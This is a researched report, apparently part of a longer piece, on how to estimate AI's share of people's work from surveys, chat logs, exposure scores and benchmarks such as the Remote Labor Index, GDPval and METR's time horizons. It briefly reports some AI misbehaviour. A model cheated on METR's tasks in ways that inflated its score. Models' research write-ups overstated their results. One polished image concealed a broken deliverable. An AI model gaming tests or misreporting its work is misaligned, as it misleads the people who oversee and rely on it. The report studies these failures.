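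Bick and colleagues think learning is one reason some people use AI for more tasks than others, since people who work out how to use it for one task can apply what they learned to other tasks. People who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. Part of the difference between people may reflect how they answer surveys, because someone who ticks boxes freely will seem to use AI for more tasks than they do. The answers also leave out AI that people don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions, so Bick and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound. But the rates could be too high where workers feel pressure to say they use AI.

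### Why chat logs point to other tasks

Bick and colleagues also compared their results with published chat data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They calculated the share of all AI use that went to each of 332 activities. The correlation between the survey's shares and the company's was only 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft. The companies' shares also correlated weakly with each other, at between 0.08 and 0.38.

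One reason is that a share of chats isn't an adoption rate. The number of chats about a task is

workers who do the task × share who use AI for it × chats per user.

Suppose that 100 people write reports and 50 people fix code. Half of each group uses AI. Each report writer who uses it has two chats, and each programmer who uses it has eight. That makes 100 chats about reports and 200 about code. Code accounts for two thirds of the chats, although AI use is equally common in both groups and fewer people fix code.

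A larger problem is how the companies match chats to tasks. Most O\*NET tasks combine an activity with the purpose it serves in a particular occupation, but the program that labels a chat usually doesn't know the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help with data for a study, the right O\*NET activity is researching topics in her area of expertise. The program may instead choose "analyze data to identify trends", which isn't on O\*NET's list for economics professors.

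Chats from many occupations therefore get classified under generic activities. Editing written materials accounts for 15% of OpenAI's chats, though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists it. The ten most common activities make up 46% to 61% of use in the chat data, compared with 22% in the survey. If researchers assign editing chats to the occupations for which O\*NET lists editing, they attribute AI use by lawyers, managers and scientists to those few occupations. Indexes of AI use by occupation that rely on this method are probably inaccurate. The same problem may inflate the figure of 68% for the share of Claude use on directly exposed tasks, because editing and other work with text are standard examples of direct exposure.

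The survey has the opposite weakness, because most people who edit never see editing among their ten activities and can report it only as part of something else, such as preparing a report. Editing makes up 0.1% of AI use in the survey, which surely underestimates how much editing AI helps with. Chat logs are better for finding out what people ask AI to do, and the survey is better for finding out which parts of their jobs it serves. The survey agrees more closely with OpenAI's and Anthropic's data about broad kinds of work. Grouping the 332 activities into 37 raises its correlation with each to 0.54, though its correlation with Microsoft's data remains low, at 0.21.

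### Agreement among raters

Eloundou and colleagues drew their human raters from their own team and from people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. These raters knew what the models could do, but few had experience of the jobs they rated. The paper reports how closely the human ratings matched GPT-4's, and how closely GPT-4's ratings matched under two versions of the instructions, but not how closely the human raters' ratings matched one another.

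| Measure | People and GPT-4: same rating | Correlation | GPT-4 with two sets of instructions: same rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 81% | 0.22 | 91% | 0.61 |
| β | 66% | 0.59 | 76% | 0.71 |
| ζ | 82% | 0.65 | 82% | 0.68 |

Most of the 81% agreement for α could be chance. People rated 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and GPT-4 rated 14% that way. If both had picked those tasks at random, they would still have agreed on 75% of all tasks (0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86). The low correlation confirms that they often disagreed about which tasks a chatbot could speed up by itself. They agreed much more about which tasks had any exposure at all. Many disagreements concerned work such as negotiation, where several people would have to change their habits, or counseling, where people expect human judgment and empathy.

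Chinese ratings from the same year show that the gap between human and model scores depends on the model. In *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023), experts gave aircraft and marine technicians an exposure score of 0.37, while GPT-4 gave them 0.09 and the Chinese model GLM gave them 0.62.

Newer models haven't reduced the disagreement between scores. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave Eloundou and colleagues' definitions to three more recent models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* gives the example of economists, who are 10% exposed according to GPT-4, just over 50% according to GPT-5 and 80% according to Claude. Some of this may reflect real progress in AI, if newer models have more up-to-date information about what AI can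 do, but that can't explain why scores from models of the same generation differ so much.

Models agree much more about how jobs rank than about how high they score. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate 44 kinds of task in each of 25 British occupational groups. Rank correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, yet the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. A cutoff exaggerates small differences. If one model gives every job 0.49 and another gives every job 0.51, the share above 0.5 is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

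Asking the same model again helps little, because Henseke and colleagues found that repeated runs produced almost the same ranking. Averaging all nine models raised the ranking's reliability from 0.75 for a single model to 0.96, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. As with workers' ratings of their own jobs, averaging doesn't remove an error that all the raters share.

### Checking a share claim against a score

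Exposure scores are most useful for spotting a claim that doesn't fit the make-up of a job. Suppose the market research analyst says she has fully delegated 90% of her work to AI. If she still spends 10 of her 40 hours interviewing customers in person, the true share can't be above 75%. Perhaps she meant that AI wrote 90% of the text in her reports, or perhaps she has given up the interviews. A researcher can't tell which from the score, but can use it to decide what to ask her.

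Checking a worker's claim against exposure scores works best with her own tasks and hours, since a published score describes an average member of her occupation. Several raters should score the tasks, based on the AI she actually uses. A court reporter's claim that AI does much of her work would look plausible beside the 2023 score of 0.96 but doubtful beside the newer score of 0.21.

A low score is a reason to question a claim that AI saves someone a lot of time, but not a claim that they use it. In Mouchel and colleagues' data, 24% of the tasks for which people demonstrably used Claude had no exposure under the new ratings. Many of these tasks included some drafting or paperwork, which AI can help with even if it can't halve the time for the whole task.

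A high exposure score can't confirm a claim, because it would be the same if nobody in the occupation had ever used AI. Receptionists, for example, have a high score, but more than nine in ten receptionists in the survey by Bick and colleagues didn't use AI for their jobs. If a receptionist says that AI does half of her work, her employer would need evidence from her own work to confirm it, such as which calls and bookings AI handled and how many she had to correct.

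## Tests of work that AI completes alone

Researchers can also give AI a whole task to complete without help and check whether the result is good enough. Such tests are especially relevant to strong share claims, which say that AI does part of the work rather than just assisting with it. Two of these tests used different kinds of work and different definitions of success, and their results were far apart. In mid-2026 the best model tested passed 16% of a set of freelance projects, although half a year earlier another model had already matched or beaten professionals on 71% of a set of office tasks.

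### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the freelance test, which was built by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork and include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

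For each project, the AI gets the client's brief and files. Three reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent automated six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had automated 38, or 15.8%. With so few projects, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Part of the increase comes from a better setup. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and work for 24 hours with over 30 professional applications, while a second AI agent criticized its drafts.

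Scale AI found that about 46% of the failed projects in its launch analysis were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The 15.8% success rate is therefore an average across projects, and AI may be able to do most of a sound editor's projects but none of an architect's.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human reviewers with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match the human pass rate on earlier models, then used it on two newer ones:

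| Model | Human reviewers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a convincing one with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The flaw shows only when someone opens the 3D model, so a reviewer or manager who looks only at the picture could wrongly believe that AI had finished the job.

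### Professional tasks graded by experts

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Its 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and either choose the better one or call it a tie. The AI's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins or ties.

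GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 13.7% on OpenAI's GDPval test, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. When OpenAI launched the test in the fall of 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, a result Arora (2025) examines in *GDPVAL*. In OpenAI's later results, the top model scored roughly 74%.

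Counting ties as successes makes these scores higher than simple win rates. If 20% of comparisons between two equally good professionals ended in a tie, each would score 60%. With the same share of ties, GPT-5.2 would have won 51% of its comparisons and lost 29%, so experts would still have clearly preferred its work. But experts can prefer one version when both are good enough to use, or when neither is. The Remote Labor Index directly measures whether a client would accept the work.

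The instructions differ too. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out that GDPval describes its tasks in detail, while freelance clients often leave things out. An analyst who is given a clear request and all the right files has less of the job left to do. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful as scores on both tests rise, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to mean that AI can do a whole profession's work.

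Some newer GDPval results don't measure the quality of the work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra used 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Using fewer turns may make GPT-6 Astra cheaper or quicker to use, but an employer can't tell from the number of turns how often the work is acceptable.

### How long a task AI can complete

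METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the two hours are how long the task takes a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and in most cases a program checks whether they succeeded. METR then fits a curve to the results. If H is the 50% horizon and t is the time a task takes a person, the curve can be written as

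chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where a larger k means that success falls faster as tasks get longer.

The horizon shrinks quickly when the work has to be more reliable. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points give a k of about 0.81, from which the rest of the curve follows:

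| Required chance of success | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |

An engineer who checks everything and can easily try again might reasonably give GPT-5 a two-hour task, but one who doesn't want to check the work would have to choose much shorter tasks. Even the last two rows may overstate what AI can do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Choosing a four-minute task instead of a 25-minute one may therefore make the AI only slightly more reliable.

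Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early 2026, METR estimated horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly.

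Cheating can make a horizon almost meaningless. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that when METR (2026) tested the model in June, its horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that broke the rules counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. In ordinary work, someone who checks only that the tests pass could mistake the same kind of cheating for finished work.

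Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore stronger evidence that AI is improving than any single horizon is evidence of how much work a person can hand over.

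METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, including those from tests of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

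A time horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't apply to other kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates did not fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music as an example of work that a skilled person can do quickly but current models can't do, while the same models can finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours.

### Research without a person's help

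Research is a harder test because nobody knows the answer in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would raise it to 51.5 and 50.2.

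Both models' write-ups overstated the results, so a lab that relied on them would overestimate how much research its AI had done, even if its staff honestly reported what they had read. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally answered the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that AI can do all of one kind of work in a project and still not produce an acceptable result.

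AI does better at some research decisions. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only carry out other people's plans. But someone had already chosen the eight problems and a way to measure progress on them, and making those choices is often a large part of research.

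In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff may have high or unusual standards for evaluations, but a researcher who has AI design evaluations also has to meet colleagues' standards.

### From a test score to a share of work

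The share of work that AI does in practice can be higher than its test score, because people can give it parts of a project. Suppose an advertisement takes a freelancer 12 hours. AI can do the script, storyboard and sound, which take her seven hours, but it can't do the animation. The Remote Labor Index would count the project as a failure, but the freelancer could still give AI 58% of the work. She can also supply facts missing from the brief, stop the AI when it misunderstands something, and repair a result that is almost right.

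People can also learn which tasks to hand over. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Although GPT-5 fails about half the time on tasks of this length, an engineer who can recognize the ones it always completes can delegate those with little checking.

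AI could also speed up research even if it fails to complete research projects alone, since researchers can use it for the parts it does well. Newsroom America mentions another METR study, a heavily redacted one from November 2026, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

The share in practice can also be lower than the score. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas an employee's tasks often depend on earlier conversations and knowledge of a particular codebase. METR therefore compares a two-hour task in its tests to two hours of work by a new hire or contractor, not by someone who knows the project. It has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole than when the work is scored by automatic checks.

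Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared test-based horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At 80% success, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the test-based horizons from a general index of AI capabilities instead of METR's direct measurements. Even a much smaller gap would matter to anyone using a horizon to estimate AI's share of their own work.

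Checking can also make it pointless to use AI for work that it sometimes does well. Suppose a task takes h hours by hand, and explaining it to AI and checking the result takes c hours. If failed attempts are worthless, trying AI first saves time on average only when

chance of success > c/h.

If a project takes 11.5 hours to do by hand and AI succeeds 15.8% of the time, using AI saves time on average only if explaining the project and checking the result take less than 1.8 hours. A studio that needs three hours for this would do better to give AI none of these projects, unless it can predict which ones will succeed.

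### Which claims are plausible

These results make it plausible that AI does several hours' worth of an engineer's coding at a time, provided she checks it. They don't support a claim that she can hand over any half-day task without checking the result. If success fell with task length as it did for GPT-5, a model that completed 12-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete tasks of about 2.2 hours 80% of the time and 19-minute tasks 95% of the time. GPT-5 was reliable only on short tasks, which also fits Anthropic's survey from the same month, August 2025, in which most staff said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. By Anthropic's strictest measure, only about a third of real coding sessions succeeded.

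An office worker could plausibly say that AI produces most of her reports at a professional standard, but a GDPval score of 71% doesn't mean that AI does 71% of her job. If tasks like GDPval's fill 15 hours of her 40-hour week and AI does 71% of that work well enough, its share of her job is about 27%, before subtracting the time she spends instructing it and checking its work.

If a studio that makes 3D models for architects claimed that AI completes half of its projects alone, that would be hard to believe, at least with the AI systems of mid-2026. The same claim would be much easier to believe from a studio that makes logos or sound effects. Similarly, a research lab could truthfully say that AI does nearly all of its engineering, as the agents did for Kirgis and colleagues. If it said that AI does nearly all of its research, it would need to show results that other researchers had accepted.
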